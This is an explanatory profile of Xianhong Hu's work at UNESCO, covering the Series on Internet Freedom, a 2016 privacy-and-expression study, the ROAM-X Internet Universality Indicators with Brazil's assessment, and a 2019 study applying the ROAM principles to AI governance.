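# Xianhong Hu's Work at UNESCO on Internet and AI Governance

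## Career at UNESCO and early work on online expression and privacy

Xianhong Hu has worked since 2006 at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. She is a programme specialist in its Communication and Information Sector, which deals with freedom of expression, media, access to information and digital policy. Much of her early work at UNESCO concerned free expression and privacy online. She then led the project that produced UNESCO's indicators for assessing a country's Internet, and she is the first-named author of its 2019 study of artificial intelligence.

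A programme specialist is a professional staff member who runs projects and gives advice. UNESCO's member states adopt policy at their General Conference, and an assistant director-general heads the sector. According to the Chinese broadcaster CRI (2026), UNESCO named Mariya Gabriel, a former foreign minister of Bulgaria, to that post in January 2026. When Hu explains a UNESCO principle at a conference, she is therefore presenting the organisation's position, and the arguments in a study she edits belong to its authors.

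Most of her work has taken place around two United Nations processes. The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005 to agree on how governments should respond to the spread of digital technology, and a yearly WSIS Forum follows up on its decisions. The summit also led to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting where governments, companies, engineers, academics and civil society discuss Internet policy. The IGF makes no binding decisions, and UNESCO has mostly used it to try out drafts and launch finished books.

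UNESCO's own position on the Internet goes by the name Internet Universality. A division of Hu's sector set it out in a concept paper of September 2013, which appears as an appendix to UNESCO's *Privacy, free expression and transparency* (2016). The paper names four principles, abbreviated as ROAM:

- **Rights**: the Internet should respect human rights and let people exercise them.
- **Openness**: technical standards should be open, and newcomers should be able to enter without a monopoly shutting them out.
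- **Accessibility to all**: this covers cables and prices, but also literacy, language, gender, disability and the skills to produce content as well as consume it.
- **Multi-stakeholder participation**: everyone with a stake should share in governing the network.

The four principles depend on each other. If few people can reach a network, few benefit from having rights on it, and access is worth much less without those rights. UNESCO's 195 member states endorsed the principles in November 2015, after a conference in Paris that March called CONNECTing the Dots.

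### Career

Hu joined UNESCO in 2006 through its Young Professionals Programme, a competitive recruitment scheme, and received her doctorate from Peking University's School of Journalism and Communication in 2007. According to World Congress on Justice with Children's *Dr. Xianhong Hu* (2024), a conference biography, she has followed the WSIS process and the IGF since 2006 and led the indicators project from 2013 to 2021. In 2016 the US State Department invited her to its International Visitor Leadership Program on Internet governance. In 2021 she joined the secretariat of the Information for All Programme (IFAP), a UNESCO intergovernmental programme on access to information, and in 2021–2022 she was also an affiliate of Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society.

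She sits on the steering committees of EuroDIG, a European forum on Internet governance, and of ICEGOV, a conference on electronic government. She has been an observer of the group that advises on the IGF's programme. She has given guest lectures at Sciences Po and Bordeaux Montaigne in France, the University of Malta, and several universities in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao.

Most of this account rests on a single text. The World Congress biography shares whole sentences with ICEGOV's *Xianhong Hu* pages for its 2024 and 2026 conferences. Organisers probably reused one biography, so the three copies do not independently confirm its claims. Berkman Klein Center's *Xianhong Hu*, an entry in the centre's own directory, confirms the Harvard link but gives no dates. The copies also disagree on one point. In ICEGOV's *Xianhong Hu* for 2023, she still leads the indicators project, two years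 after the end date in the other versions. There is no particular reason to doubt the posts and degrees, but speaker biographies are less reliable about who did what in joint work, so the verbs describing her part in it need checking.

### The Series on Internet Freedom

According to the biographies, Hu initiated the UNESCO Series on Internet Freedom in 2011. UNESCO commissioned outside experts to write these studies of law and policy online, and the series had eight volumes by the end of 2016.

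Five researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute wrote the first, *Freedom of Connection, Freedom of Expression*. Its lead author, William Dutton, explained the idea behind it at the IGF in Vilnius in September 2010, in a session transcribed in Internet Governance Forum's *Freedom of Connection* (2010). He argued that freedom of expression usually grows or shrinks as a by-product of people pursuing other goals, such as helping an industry or securing a network. He called this an "ecology of games". Victoria Nash, a co-author, gave two examples. France had moved to disconnect people who shared files illegally, a copyright measure that also silences them. A US child-protection law led libraries with state subsidies to install filters, which could limit what adults read. A study of censorship laws alone would therefore miss much of what restricts speech online.

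The second volume, *Global Survey on Internet Privacy and Freedom of Expression* (Mendel, Puddephatt and colleagues, 2012), covered privacy, reviewing the international standards and giving UNESCO's recommendations to states and companies. The third, *Fostering Freedom Online* (MacKinnon, Hickok and colleagues), examined Internet intermediaries, meaning the search engines, social networks and access providers that stand between authors and audiences. The next three dealt with digital safety for journalists, online hate speech, and more than 50 declarations of principles for governing the Internet. The seventh was the 2016 study of privacy, expression and transparency. UNESCO launched the eighth, on encryption and human rights, in December 2016 after that year's IGF in Guadalajara (Zaza, *Why Privacy Matters*).

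UNESCO's staff commissioned the work, commented on drafts, arranged consultations and presented the results. Hu's documented role fits that description. Dutton (2010), in *Freedom of Connection*, gives "special thanks" to her "for her comments and guidance" on the first volume. Internet Governance Forum's *Internet Privacy and Freedom of Expression* (2012), the proposal for the second volume's launch, lists her as remote moderator for online participants. She presented the series at the IGF in Brazil in November 2015. In the transcript, Internet Governance Forum's *Launching UNESCO Internet Freedom Series Publications* (2015), she ends by asking panellists and the audience for comments on the current volumes and subjects for new ones. A year later she was rapporteur of Internet Governance Forum's *UNESCO Workshop* (2016).

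The series' starting date is less clear. The series note in the 2016 volume dates the first commissions to 2009 and credits UNESCO without naming any individual. Dutton, Dopatka and colleagues (2010) posted the first volume, *Freedom of Connection*, online in August 2010, and UNESCO published it as a book in 2011. The 2009 date may therefore refer to the start of commissioning and the 2011 date to the first volume's publication. But 2011 is a poor date for the series' initiation, since Dutton had already thanked Hu for her guidance in the summer of 2010. Hu was certainly working on the series from its first volume, but only the biographies claim that the idea for it was hers.

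The same caution applies to two handbooks for reporters. According to her biographies, Hu "conducted" UNESCO's publications on investigative journalism, including *Story-Based Inquiry* and the *Global Investigative Journalism Casebook*. She did not write them. *Strategies To Seek Funding For Investigative Journalism*, a webinar page of the Global Investigative Journalism Network, lists Mark Lee Hunter as principal author of the first and editor of the second. UNESCO first published *Story-Based Inquiry*, a manual of investigative method, in 2009, and the cover of a new edition (Hunter, 2026) names only Hunter. "Conducted" most likely means that Hu managed the publications for UNESCO, which would be ordinary work in her post.

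### The 2016 study of privacy, expression and transparency

The seventh volume of the series best shows the kind of work Hu was helping to publish. UNESCO commissioned it in January 2015 from Joseph Cannataci and five colleagues in a research group on security, technology and privacy at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands. Six months later Cannataci became the first UN Special Rapporteur on privacy, an independent expert who reports to the UN. The group tested its draft at the IGF in Brazil, where Cannataci told the audience that privacy was "more alive than ever", according to Digital Watch's *Balancing privacy and transparency to promote freedom online*. The group thanks UNESCO colleagues, "especially Dr Xianhong Hu", for suggesting a number of edits. It does not specify which edits, so the arguments are the group's alone, and under the volume's disclaimer they do not commit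 UNESCO.

The study concerns freedom of expression, privacy and transparency. Freedom of expression covers both imparting and seeking information. Privacy protects a sphere in which a person can develop, and gives that person control over personal information. Transparency means that documents and processes are open to the public. Cannataci and colleagues rank transparency below the other two because, in their view, it is not a fundamental right and its value comes from the right to information and from its benefits to democracy and accountability. Speaking for UNESCO at the 2015 launch, Hu had put the relation more simply: "Transparency is part of free expression in our concept."

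Privacy and freedom of expression support each other more often than they conflict. People work out unpopular opinions in private before they voice them. A source talks to a journalist only if the conversation stays confidential, and victims of abuse may report it only if they can remain anonymous. Free expression also protects privacy, because people must be free to reveal that a company has leaked its customers' data or that a state is spying on its citizens. The paper cites Edward Snowden's disclosures of mass surveillance as an example.

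Free expression can conflict with privacy in several ways. Some speech intrudes on a person's peace, such as spam or a flood of messages from an acquaintance. The harder cases arise when one person's story includes someone else, as when a celebrity's memoir of her marriage also reveals her former husband's private life. Cannataci and colleagues argue that someone recounting her own life has a stronger claim to speak, even if she exposes others, than someone who merely talks about other people. They also warn that governments can use privacy law to protect officials from journalists and biographers.

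Transparency threatens privacy when public records contain personal details. Records that may be harmless in separate courthouses become a problem when a computer gathers them into one file, and the authors cite the US Supreme Court on the "vast difference" between scattered records and a computerised summary. Yet transparency also protects privacy, since people can defend their data only if the organisations holding it have to disclose how they use it and when they lose it. Nearly all the disputes involve privacy. The authors describe no real conflict between transparency and expression, and find that each supports the other. A free press brings official information to the people who need it, and free speech is less useful without that information.

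### When a right may give way

For settling such disputes the study relies on a test from international human rights law. A restriction on a right has to meet four conditions:

1. It is set out in law, in clear and narrow terms.
2. It serves a legitimate purpose. For freedom of expression, Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows only the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals.
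3. It is necessary for that purpose.
4. It is proportionate, so that the damage to the right is no greater than the purpose warrants.

Frank La Rue, then the head of Hu's sector, explains in the foreword that the conditions are meant to keep limits exceptional and preserve the essence of the right. Lawmakers can do some of the balancing in advance, for instance by requiring postal workers, lawyers and doctors to keep information confidential. Courts do the rest case by case. When a magazine writes about a public figure, the European Court of Human Rights asks, among other things, whether the article adds to a debate of general interest, whether it is accurate and what official functions the person holds.

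The paper then discusses a case in which a court moved the boundary. In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two notices, on a ministry's order, for the forced sale of properties to recover social security debts. One property belonged to Mario Costeja González. The notices later went online, and in 2009 a Google search for his name still led to them, although the sale was long over. The newspaper refused to erase them. Spain's data protection agency rejected his complaint against the newspaper but ordered Google to remove the links. Google appealed, arguing that its parent company in California fell outside the EU's data protection directive, that its Spanish subsidiary did not run the search engine, and that neither company controlled the personal data in other people's web pages.

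In May 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Google, holding that a search engine operator is responsible for the personal data it processes and that Google was subject to EU law because of its establishment in Spain. An operator must, on request, remove links from the results for a person's name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant, out of date or excessive, even when the original page is lawful and stays online. The court reasoned that a search on a name assembles a structured profile of someone's life, which no single page does. As a rule, the person's privacy outweighs both the operator's profits and the public's interest in finding the page, with an exception for people who play a role in public life.

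Cannataci and colleagues call this a "right to de-listing", which is more accurate than the popular "right to be forgotten" because nothing disappears from the web. They are wary of the ruling because it leaves a private company to weigh two human rights against each other, using vague criteria, before any judge has seen the case. A company that fears a penalty will tend to remove too much. Citing a House of Lords committee, they add that small search engines lack the staff to examine thousands of requests. If the duty extends to Google's worldwide site, as European data protection authorities wanted, European law will determine what people elsewhere can find. They question how much practical privacy the ruling provides, but are certain that it has eroded the right to receive information. They also mention a milder remedy suggested by the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, a right of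 reply beside the search result.

The objection about who decides seems the strongest of these, because the four-part test treats every limit on access to information as an exception that needs justification. The court's "as a rule" reverses this for searches on a name, where access now needs the justification. One can defend the reversal on the grounds that a profile assembled by machine is a new kind of intrusion. The paper's remarks on computerised records suggest this defence, but the paper never quite connects the two arguments.

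Their recommendations are mainly for states. Exceptions to either right should be narrow and open to scrutiny by courts. Defamation and invasion of privacy online should no longer be crimes, partly so that officials cannot use privacy to censor. States should not force people to register under their real names, except where security requires it and the user consents, and they should encourage encryption, with subsidies if necessary. Public bodies should be required to design privacy protection into their systems. On surveillance, they want the law to separate police work from intelligence work and to make the agencies answer to a supervising body, such as a court. Where an urgent case leaves no time for a warrant, they suggest requiring a report afterwards.

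The study recommends that companies publish their rules for removing content, apply them narrowly and let users appeal. In return, the law should shield companies from liability for what others post. WILMap's *Privacy, Free Expression and Transparency*, a summary from Stanford Law School, also points out that a right to information limited to government files is too narrow, because companies now hold so much of the information that matters to people. The study also recommends compulsory media and information literacy lessons from primary school onward.

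The authors object that terms such as "national security" and "public order" are vague enough to negate a right. Yet they recommend that every organisation be obliged to give notice of data breaches except in cases that raise pressing "State security and public order concerns", an exemption that a government could use to hide a breach.

The recommendations use the ROAM principles as an additional check. Anyone balancing two rights should also ask how the result affects openness and accessibility, and whether the people concerned took part in the decision. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists Hu as moderator of the session at the June 2017 WSIS Forum where UNESCO presented its new research on privacy. The speakers included David Kaye, the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression. According to Digital Watch's *Strengthening privacy, encryption and source protection for media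 freedom and internet development* (2017), Hu opened with Internet Universality and the four ROAM principles, which she presented as offering a holistic view.

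## The Internet Universality Indicators

UNESCO's Internet Universality Indicators give governments a way to assess how far their countries follow the four ROAM principles. Governments that endorsed the principles in 2015 had no such method. The indicators are questions about a country's Internet, each with a note of the evidence researchers should collect to answer it.

UNESCO already had a model for the Internet indicators. In 2008 its International Programme for the Development of Communication (IPDC), an intergovernmental body, adopted a similar set for the media. By mid-2018 researchers had finished or begun almost 30 national studies with them, according to the draft Internet framework (UNESCO, 2018). The IPDC's council authorised further work on indicators in November 2014. That year Andrew Puddephatt, a co-author of UNESCO's 2012 survey of online privacy, led exploratory work on what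 to measure.

The main work began in April 2017, when UNESCO held a competitive tender and chose a consortium led by the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil society organisations. David Souter, who runs the British consultancy ict Development Associates, led the research with support from Anri van der Spuy. Anriette Esterhuysen coordinated the team, which also drew on two regional research institutes, LIRNEasia and Research ICT Africa. Sweden's development agency, the Internet Society and ICANN, which oversees the domain name system, funded the work, and fifteen outside experts advised on it.

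### The consultation

UNESCO first asked people around the world what an assessment should cover. Hu and Chat Garcia Ramilo of APC moderated one of these consultations in Bangkok on 29 July 2017, at the Asia-Pacific regional Internet governance forum. Participants discussed priorities under each of the four principles and under a fifth heading for cross-cutting issues, the X in ROAM-X.

Some of the suggestions UNESCO (2017) recorded were easy to turn into measures. Naveed Haq of the Internet Society proposed checking how many government websites people with disabilities can use. Winston Roberts, from the international federation of library associations, wanted the indicators to cover the quality of access and access in rural areas. Others were much harder to measure. Sunil Abraham of India's Centre for Internet and Society thought governments should rewrite their laws with everyone taking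 part, but also that companies had failed to limit harm when left to regulate themselves.

Anja Kovacs of the Internet Democracy Project raised two problems with the indicators' design. She said the categories overlap, because online abuse of women in India also affects their access. She also said digital rights change so fast that the indicators might be useless in ten years.

The 2018 draft covers several of these points. It includes an indicator on self-censorship in response to online abuse, particularly among women and children, and provides for a review every five years. It also suggests that researchers pay attention to migrants and refugees, whom Kovacs had also mentioned. These similarities do not prove that the Bangkok session influenced the draft, since the first round included meetings at 26 events in 22 countries and drew 198 online contributions. UNESCO's account quotes eight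 participants but not Hu, so it shows only that she helped run the discussion.

A second round, from December 2017, invited comments on a full draft and brought 138 more online contributions. In May 2018 researchers in Brazil, Ecuador, Nigeria and Pakistan checked whether evidence for each indicator could be found. Teams in Brazil, Senegal and Thailand then tested parts of the framework on real data. In November 2018 the IPDC's council endorsed the framework's use "on a voluntary basis". UNESCO (2019) announced its publication on 9 April 2019.

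### From a question to the evidence

The published framework has 303 indicators, of which 109 are "core" indicators for teams without the time or money to assess them all. The Communication Initiative's *UNESCO's Internet Universality Indicators*, a summary for people working in development, reports 25 themes and 124 questions. The themes fall into five categories, one for each letter of ROAM-X. Rights and accessibility have six themes each, openness and the cross-cutting category have five each, and multi-stakeholder participation has three. A separate group of contextual indicators, such as national income and life expectancy, helps readers interpret the results.

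Each question has one or more indicators, which may be quantitative (the share of people online), institutional (whether a law or regulator exists) or qualitative (findings from interviews and credible reports). For example, question C.2 in the rights category concerns whether the government blocks or filters the Internet, or particular sites and apps, on what grounds and how openly. All four of its indicators are core ones. Brazil's researchers addressed them in UNESCO's *Assessing Internet Development in Brazil* (2019), the first national assessment to be completed.

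| What researchers look for | What they found in Brazil, as of August 2018 |
|---|---|
| The law on blocking and filtering, including oversight | The 2014 Civil Rights Framework for the Internet forbids both, but electoral law allows a 24-hour suspension of sites that break it |
| Evidence of actual blocking | No requests from the federal government; nine court cases since 2015, four of which led to a block |
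| Internet shutdowns and other limits on connection | No shutdowns, though the blocks on WhatsApp might count as partial ones |
| Numbers and trend of content removals over three years | 2,184 removal requests to Google through court orders in 2015–2017, with the number of requests rising |

The list of nine cases came from InternetLab, a Brazilian civil society organisation. Judges ordered WhatsApp blocked three times because it had not handed over user data: for about 12 hours in December 2015, 24 hours in May 2016 and four hours in July 2016. The president of the Supreme Court lifted the last block as disproportionate. The fourth block targeted Tudo sobre Todos, a site that had published the personal data of millions of people, and was still in force when the researchers finished.

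In the researchers' view, only the block on Tudo sobre Todos had a proper basis in the 2014 law. The article that judges had cited against WhatsApp allows them to suspend unlawful handling of data but not, the researchers argued, to switch off a whole service. They therefore recommended that judges avoid orders broad enough to block entire apps.

The framework is most useful in a case like this. A yes-or-no answer about government blocking would have been "no" for Brazil and would have left out that courts ordered the blocks. A score out of ten would not have helped much either, because the remedy depends on which article the judges had misapplied.

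### How an assessment works

Governments, companies, universities and civil society groups can all use the framework to begin an assessment, which UNESCO's guide divides into eight steps. The Communication Initiative lists Hu as the contact point for interested countries. She concluded from the early assessments that the process should start with dialogue and build consensus by forming a national advisory board from all the groups concerned.

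In Brazil, the initiative came from NIC.br, the non-profit body that runs the .br domain, through its research centre Cetic.br. Four researchers did most of the work in July and August 2018, with João Brant as coordinator. They read laws, surveys and official statistics, sent requests for information and consulted 26 organisations, from the telecommunications regulator to an association of blind people. Cetic.br's staff gathered much of the data.

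Three international reviewers then read the report, and the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) validated it. The committee has 21 members from government, business, civil society and academia. UNESCO published the findings as a book in November 2019, with separate recommendations for government, judges, companies, civil society, and the academic and technical community. The book credits Hu and Lucy Levinson with "UNESCO Project Coordination".

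These checks were less independent than they sound. One of the three reviewers, Souter, had led the research for the framework. NIC.br is the executive arm of CGI.br, so the committee was validating its own organisation's work. The committee was also a subject of the report. Much of the chapter on multi-stakeholder participation concerns it, and the executive summary calls it a "unique Internet governance model". The praise may well be deserved, as other countries treat CGI.br as a model, but this part of the report needed a reader with no stake in it. UNESCO's *Internet Universality ROAM-X Indicators October 2025 Newsletter* (2025) describes validation workshops in other countries, where participants from each country discussed the findings and refined the recommendations.

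Brazil has some of the best Internet statistics in the developing world, but even these are sometimes too imprecise to compare groups. In 2017, 67 per cent of Brazilians had used the Internet in the previous three months, including 70 per cent of white respondents and 56 per cent of Indigenous ones. That gap would matter a great deal to policy, but the survey had a margin of error of 11 percentage points for Indigenous people, and the researchers concluded that they could not treat the difference as statistically valid. Where such data do not exist, researchers use international sources such as the World Bank, according to Alexandre Barbosa, the head of Cetic.br.

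### Who made it, and how far it has spread

According to her biographies, Hu led the project from 2013 to 2021. Colleagues have credited other people with the design. In IGF's *High-Level Launch Advancing Internet Universality 2.0* (2024), a session transcript, Tawfik Jelassi, then head of the Communication and Information Sector, called Souter "the architect of the initial version". In IGF's *ROAM-X Driving WSIS Implementation and Digital Cooperation* (2025), from the next forum, Tatevik Grigoryan of UNESCO introduced Guy Berger, a former UNESCO director, as "the father of the original ROAM-X indicators". These descriptions are compatible with Hu's biographies, since Souter and the consortium did the research and drafting, while Hu ran the project as a member of UNESCO's staff, took part in the consultations and dealt with the countries that wanted to use the indicators.

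UNESCO reported progress in 16 countries in November 2019 and presented assessments in 21 a year later. Hu's slides list 44 countries as under assessment since 2019. Jelassi said in December 2024 that more than 40 countries had used the indicators. The most recent count is in Cetic.br's *Avaliação do Desenvolvimento da Internet no Brasil* (2026), Brazil's second assessment, where the head of NIC.br writes that 40 other countries have produced reports since Brazil's first. Including Brazil, that makes 41, or about a fifth of UNESCO's member states. Hu's total is slightly higher, probably because it includes countries that had started assessments but not finished them.

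### The 2024 revision

UNESCO began to revise the framework in late 2023, according to the programme of the IGF (2024), and launched the new version at the 2024 forum in Riyadh on 15 December. Countries that had used the original complained mainly about its length. Souter said at the launch that researchers had used very few of the roughly 200 optional indicators because of the work involved.

The new version has 49 core questions and 88 core indicators, according to *Launch of revised framework* (2024), a post on an information literacy blog. Jelassi said the revision cut the questions by 63 per cent and the indicators by 56 per cent. Based on the totals published in 2019, the cuts would be about 60 and 71 per cent, so he must have been counting from a different base. Souter hopes that teams will now answer everything on the shorter list and add questions of their own.

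The revision also changed what countries measure. In Brazil's second assessment, the cross-cutting category has new themes on environmental impact and on advanced digital technologies, mainly AI. The theme on legal and ethical aspects of the Internet is gone, and so is the separate theme on open technical standards.

In 2018 the drafters had named AI as a technology that would require continual review, and Hu's 2019 study applied the ROAM principles to it separately. Now every country that uses the indicators has to look at AI, though it is less clear what they should look for. At the launch, Vint Cerf, a Google executive who helped design the Internet's basic protocols, doubted that anyone yet knew what to measure to tell whether AI was working well. Esterhuysen, who was chairing, replied that the revision was "not overly ambitious" on this point. As she recalled it, countries mainly have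 to assess whether they are at least discussing the challenges of AI.

That standard is low, and a government could meet it with a strategy document. Brazil has a national AI strategy from 2021, a plan for 2024–2028, and a bill that the Senate passed in 2024 and the lower house was still considering when Cetic.br reported. Even so, the researchers found no public mechanism for assessing the risks of algorithms and very few programmes that teach people to think critically about AI, and they called the country's preparation fragmented. The AI theme can therefore produce real criticism, but that depends more on the research team than on the questions.

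### Voluntary, unranked and dependent on official data

UNESCO does not rank countries with the indicators, and the 2018 draft describes them as unsuitable for ranking. Their stated aim is to help countries in different circumstances improve their own Internet. When Esterhuysen asked at the launch whether a poorly connected country should fear a low ranking, Jelassi answered, "We are not in the business of rankings", and said that UNESCO had never ranked its member states in 80 years.

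There are good practical reasons not to rank countries. A government that expects to come last has good reason to refuse an assessment, and ministries will give researchers more documents if the results won't be used in a ranking. But the countries with the most to hide can decline to take part, and those that ignore their own reports face no consequences.

UNESCO is also not entirely consistent about comparison. One core indicator is a country's rank in a UN index of online participation, where Brazil had risen from 37th to 12th of 193 countries by 2018. At the 2025 forum, Davide Storti, a UNESCO programme specialist, recommended the framework partly as "a way to compare" countries' positions.

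The dependence on official information seems the more serious limit. A team can work without a government's approval, but it still needs the government's records. One question in the rights category concerns whether police interception of communications is necessary and proportionate. The Brazilian team found official figures of about 1,500 interceptions of Internet calls and 1,000 of emails a month. It could not find out how many the authorities had requested, so it could not tell how often judges refused. Brazil is a democracy with an access-to-information law and a well-funded research centre. In a country without these, the questions on surveillance and censorship will be the hardest to answer and the ones where an answer matters most. Souter advises teams to use the best credible sources available and to recommend better data collection.

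### Whether assessments have changed policy

At the 2024 launch, Jelassi gave two examples of the indicators' influence. He said that the findings in Argentina had led the research team to propose ways of closing gaps in data protection, and that the assessment in Senegal had helped the government carry out its digital strategy and its plan for high-speed networks. However, the Argentine team had only proposed changes, the Senegalese government already had its strategy, and Jelassi was presenting his own organisation's product.

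Barbosa made a stronger claim for Brazil, crediting the assessment with a later improvement in the country's data protection law. Brazil enacted the law in August 2018, while the researchers were still working. The president vetoed the part that created a supervisory authority, arguing that Congress could not set up a public body without a bill from the executive. The researchers recommended an independent authority, but the government had already promised a new bill, and it created the authority by executive order before UNESCO published the report in November 2019.

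That first authority answered directly to the presidency, so it was not the independent body the researchers had asked for. It has since become a regulatory agency, which is closer to their recommendation. The assessment may have added to the pressure for this change, but it is hard to argue that it was the cause, because the executive order already provided for a review after two years that could give the authority more autonomy.

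The most specific evidence that the indicators are useful comes from Fiji, where UNESCO followed the national assessment with a workshop on the government's new digital strategy. The officials who had written the strategy believed they had consulted two-thirds of government departments. Esterhuysen, who took part in the workshop, told the 2025 forum that about eight ministries had never heard of the strategy. When participants applied the ROAM-X questions to the text, they found little on rights apart from data protection and almost nothing on gender. UNESCO had designed the questions to assess a country's Internet, but Esterhuysen concluded that they worked just as well on a policy the government had yet to carry out.

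## The 2019 study of artificial intelligence

While UNESCO was still drafting the indicators, Hu began applying the same four principles to artificial intelligence. The work led to *Steering AI and Advanced ICTs for Knowledge Societies* (2019), a 197-page study in the Series on Internet Freedom, also published in Chinese, Russian and Spanish. ICTs are information and communication technologies, and "knowledge societies" is UNESCO's term for societies in which people can find, create and use information for their own development. This account is based on UNESCO's research preview, a transcript of the launch and library catalogue records, so it only outlines the study's argument.

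### From conference sessions to a book

Hu moderated the first session on 21 December 2017, at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in Geneva. About 80 people came, according to the IGF's *Workshop 0F66 report* (2017), for which she took the notes. In the IGF's transcript, *Exploring Implications of Big and Artificial Intelligence for Knowledge Societies and SDGs* (2017), she opens by telling the audience that UNESCO has "no assumptions" and wants to brainstorm. She then immediately presents the four ROAM principles as values for AI and big data too.

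Sophie Kwasny of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, warned that anonymised data can often be traced back to a person. Nanjira Sambuli of the Web Foundation said that no technology makes up for a lack of political will to protect rights, and that developing countries too often serve as test sites. Playing devil's advocate, Tereza Bartonickova of the Oxford Internet Institute asked whether people should share all their data to make AI better if anonymisation worked.

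Hu addressed the question in closing. She said someone had told her to get over privacy because it was lost forever, but added, "I'm not convinced." She believed that values such as privacy define our humanity. Her reply expressed a conviction more than it answered the question, since Bartonickova had assumed for the sake of argument that the privacy problem was solved.

Hu spoke about AI again in May 2018 at RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology. The session description, RightsCon's *Harnessing Big Data and Artificial Intelligence to Advance Knowledge Societies* (2018), already includes a warning about AI that moderates content without human judgement or due process. UNESCO reused the passage for a larger session at the IGF in Paris that November. Hu and Macarena Rivera Lam were the rapporteurs for that session.

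In Paris, Thomas Hughes, the head of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, asked UNESCO to "test the ROAM principles" to see whether they covered AI. The transcript, the Internet Governance Forum's *Artificial Intelligence for Human Rights and SDGs* (2018), also records that Hughes wanted developers to assess a system's effects on human rights before releasing it, even if that meant a delay. Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher at Slovenia's Jožef Stefan Institute, disagreed, calling delayed deployment unrealistic because the companies were competing with each other.

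The next day UNESCO held a public discussion at the Mozilla Foundation in Paris. The agenda, Internet Society France's *Open Discussion on Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to advance Knowledge Societies* (2018), includes a session on turning the ROAM principles into AI governance, with David Souter and Alexandre Barbosa from the indicators project on the panel.

Hu later said that the research took a year and involved a team of six, with 20 international experts reviewing the text. The team must have reached its main findings by the spring of 2019. Digital Watch's *UNESCO* (2019) reported that UNESCO presented a summary in March, and ITU's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Strengthen Journalism and Media* (2019) lists a WSIS Forum session on the findings about journalism, which Hu moderated in April.

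The preview credits five people: Hu, Bhanu Neupane, Lucia Flores Echaiz, Prateek Sibal and Macarena Rivera Lam. The sixth team member may have helped without writing. ICEGOV's *Session Chair '23* (2023) lists Hu as a co-author of the study, while a later ICEGOV biography describes her as having "lead-authored" it. The two descriptions are compatible, and the library record for Hu, Neupane and colleagues (2019), *Steering AI and advanced ICTs for knowledge societies*, supports the stronger one by listing her first in a non-alphabetical order. The record doesn't show who wrote which chapter, so the arguments are best attributed to all five.

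### The launch in Berlin

UNESCO launched the study on 27 November 2019 in a one-hour session at the IGF in Berlin. The audience could take home a leaflet, and Hu promised that the full text, a "200-page brick", would be online within weeks.

The transcript, the Internet Governance Forum's *Formulating Policy Options for Big Data and AI Development* (2019), comes from live captions and does not label Hu as a speaker. However, the moderator introduces the person who will present the study, and the Forum's page for the session lists Hu as the presenter. A news report, Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Launches Publication on Artificial Intelligence for Sustainable Development* (2019), also names her as the presenter.

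When the moderator asked all the speakers to describe themselves in seven words, Hu said, "I think I am an advocate of ROAM principles." She singled out the recommendation that countries apply the Internet Universality Indicators, because AI needs a robust Internet to develop.

### Rights, openness and access

The authors use "AI" loosely, for a range of applications built from data, algorithms, hardware, connectivity and storage. They regard these as part of the same ecosystem as the Internet, and that is their reason for applying the ROAM principles. UNESCO's research preview sets out options for each group under every principle, of which these are the main ones:

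| Principle | Governments | Companies and engineers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights | Make AI transparent and accountable, and give victims redress | Assess the risks of AI applications to human rights | Academics study personalised content; journalists investigate bias |
| Openness | Regulate monopolies; open publicly funded data and source code | Develop their own norms against risky or anti-competitive behaviour | Academics develop open data standards; civil society watches for hidden uses of AI |
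| Access | Support research, coding courses and affordable hardware | Offer cheaper connectivity, hardware and software | Universities teach online; civil society publishes in more languages |
| Multi-stakeholder participation | Adopt a multi-stakeholder framework for AI policy | Join public policymaking and involve outsiders in their terms of service | Academics study how to make such processes last; journalists take part and report on them |

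*Steering AI and Advanced ICTs for Knowledge Societies* devotes its longest chapter, about 40 pages, to human rights. It argues that personalised feeds help people find information but expose them to fewer ideas. It also argues that AI could help detect privacy abuses, though companies already use it to profile people and to identify people in anonymised data. It calls consent-based data protection vital but too narrow to address every privacy concern.

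Journalists can use AI to search and verify material, and Hu mentioned investigations that scan millions of records. But AI also helps advertising move to platforms that hold more data, which weakens newsrooms financially, and it can automate attacks on reporters. The study adds that biased data and algorithms have led to racial and other discrimination, and that people have used elements of AI to manipulate voters with precisely targeted disinformation.

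The study's discussion of openness begins with the "black box" problem, in which some machine-learning systems are too complex for humans to understand how they work. The study identifies a systemic risk when such systems interact. If one model's output becomes another's input, an error could pass through both, and someone inspecting either model might never find its origin. According to the study, disclosure can clarify what an algorithm is meant to do, but it does not make the algorithm intelligible. The study suggests that audits of an AI system's results could help, as could AI that partly explains its own workings. Jai Vipra of the Indian organisation IT for Change argued similarly at the launch that governments can regulate an algorithm's outputs even where they cannot fully examine the algorithm.

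Open data makes it easier for newcomers to train AI, but someone who combines several open datasets may be able to identify the people in them. Competition in open markets encourages innovation, but it may also tempt firms to ignore the ethical practices that safe AI requires.

The study's remedies are weakest on this last danger. It recommends that governments keep markets competitive, which could increase the temptation, and suggests that companies resist it through self-regulation. A firm that fears losing to a less careful rival has little reason to follow a voluntary norm. The general recommendations at the end of the preview are firmer and include "requiring" safeguards from market actors, though without naming who would enforce them.

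Access has a wider meaning in the study than in the indicators because it also covers who can build AI, which takes data, research, trained staff and specialised hardware. AI can help people with disabilities, support more languages and preserve documents. But large technology firms own much of the user data, and leading research centres draw talent away from other places. The result is an AI divide, meaning unequal access to these resources within and between countries.

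Grobelnik had taken a more optimistic view in Paris. He said that everything relevant was free, that high-school pupils could understand the main method, and that the real obstacles were fear and lack of knowledge. He was talking mainly about software and tutorials, and conceded that the most valuable data might not be available. The study also mentions free or cheap resources, such as open data repositories and cloud services, but free code is of limited use to a university without the staff or computers to run it.

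### Who takes part, and who is left out

The study supports multi-stakeholder governance on the grounds that AI is too complex and uncertain for any one group to govern well. Governments are less likely to make decisions "in ignorance" if they consult engineers, companies, academics and civil society. The study recommends that these processes be inclusive, transparent and accountable. It also recommends that they be timely, which is hard to reconcile with the other aims when technology changes quickly.

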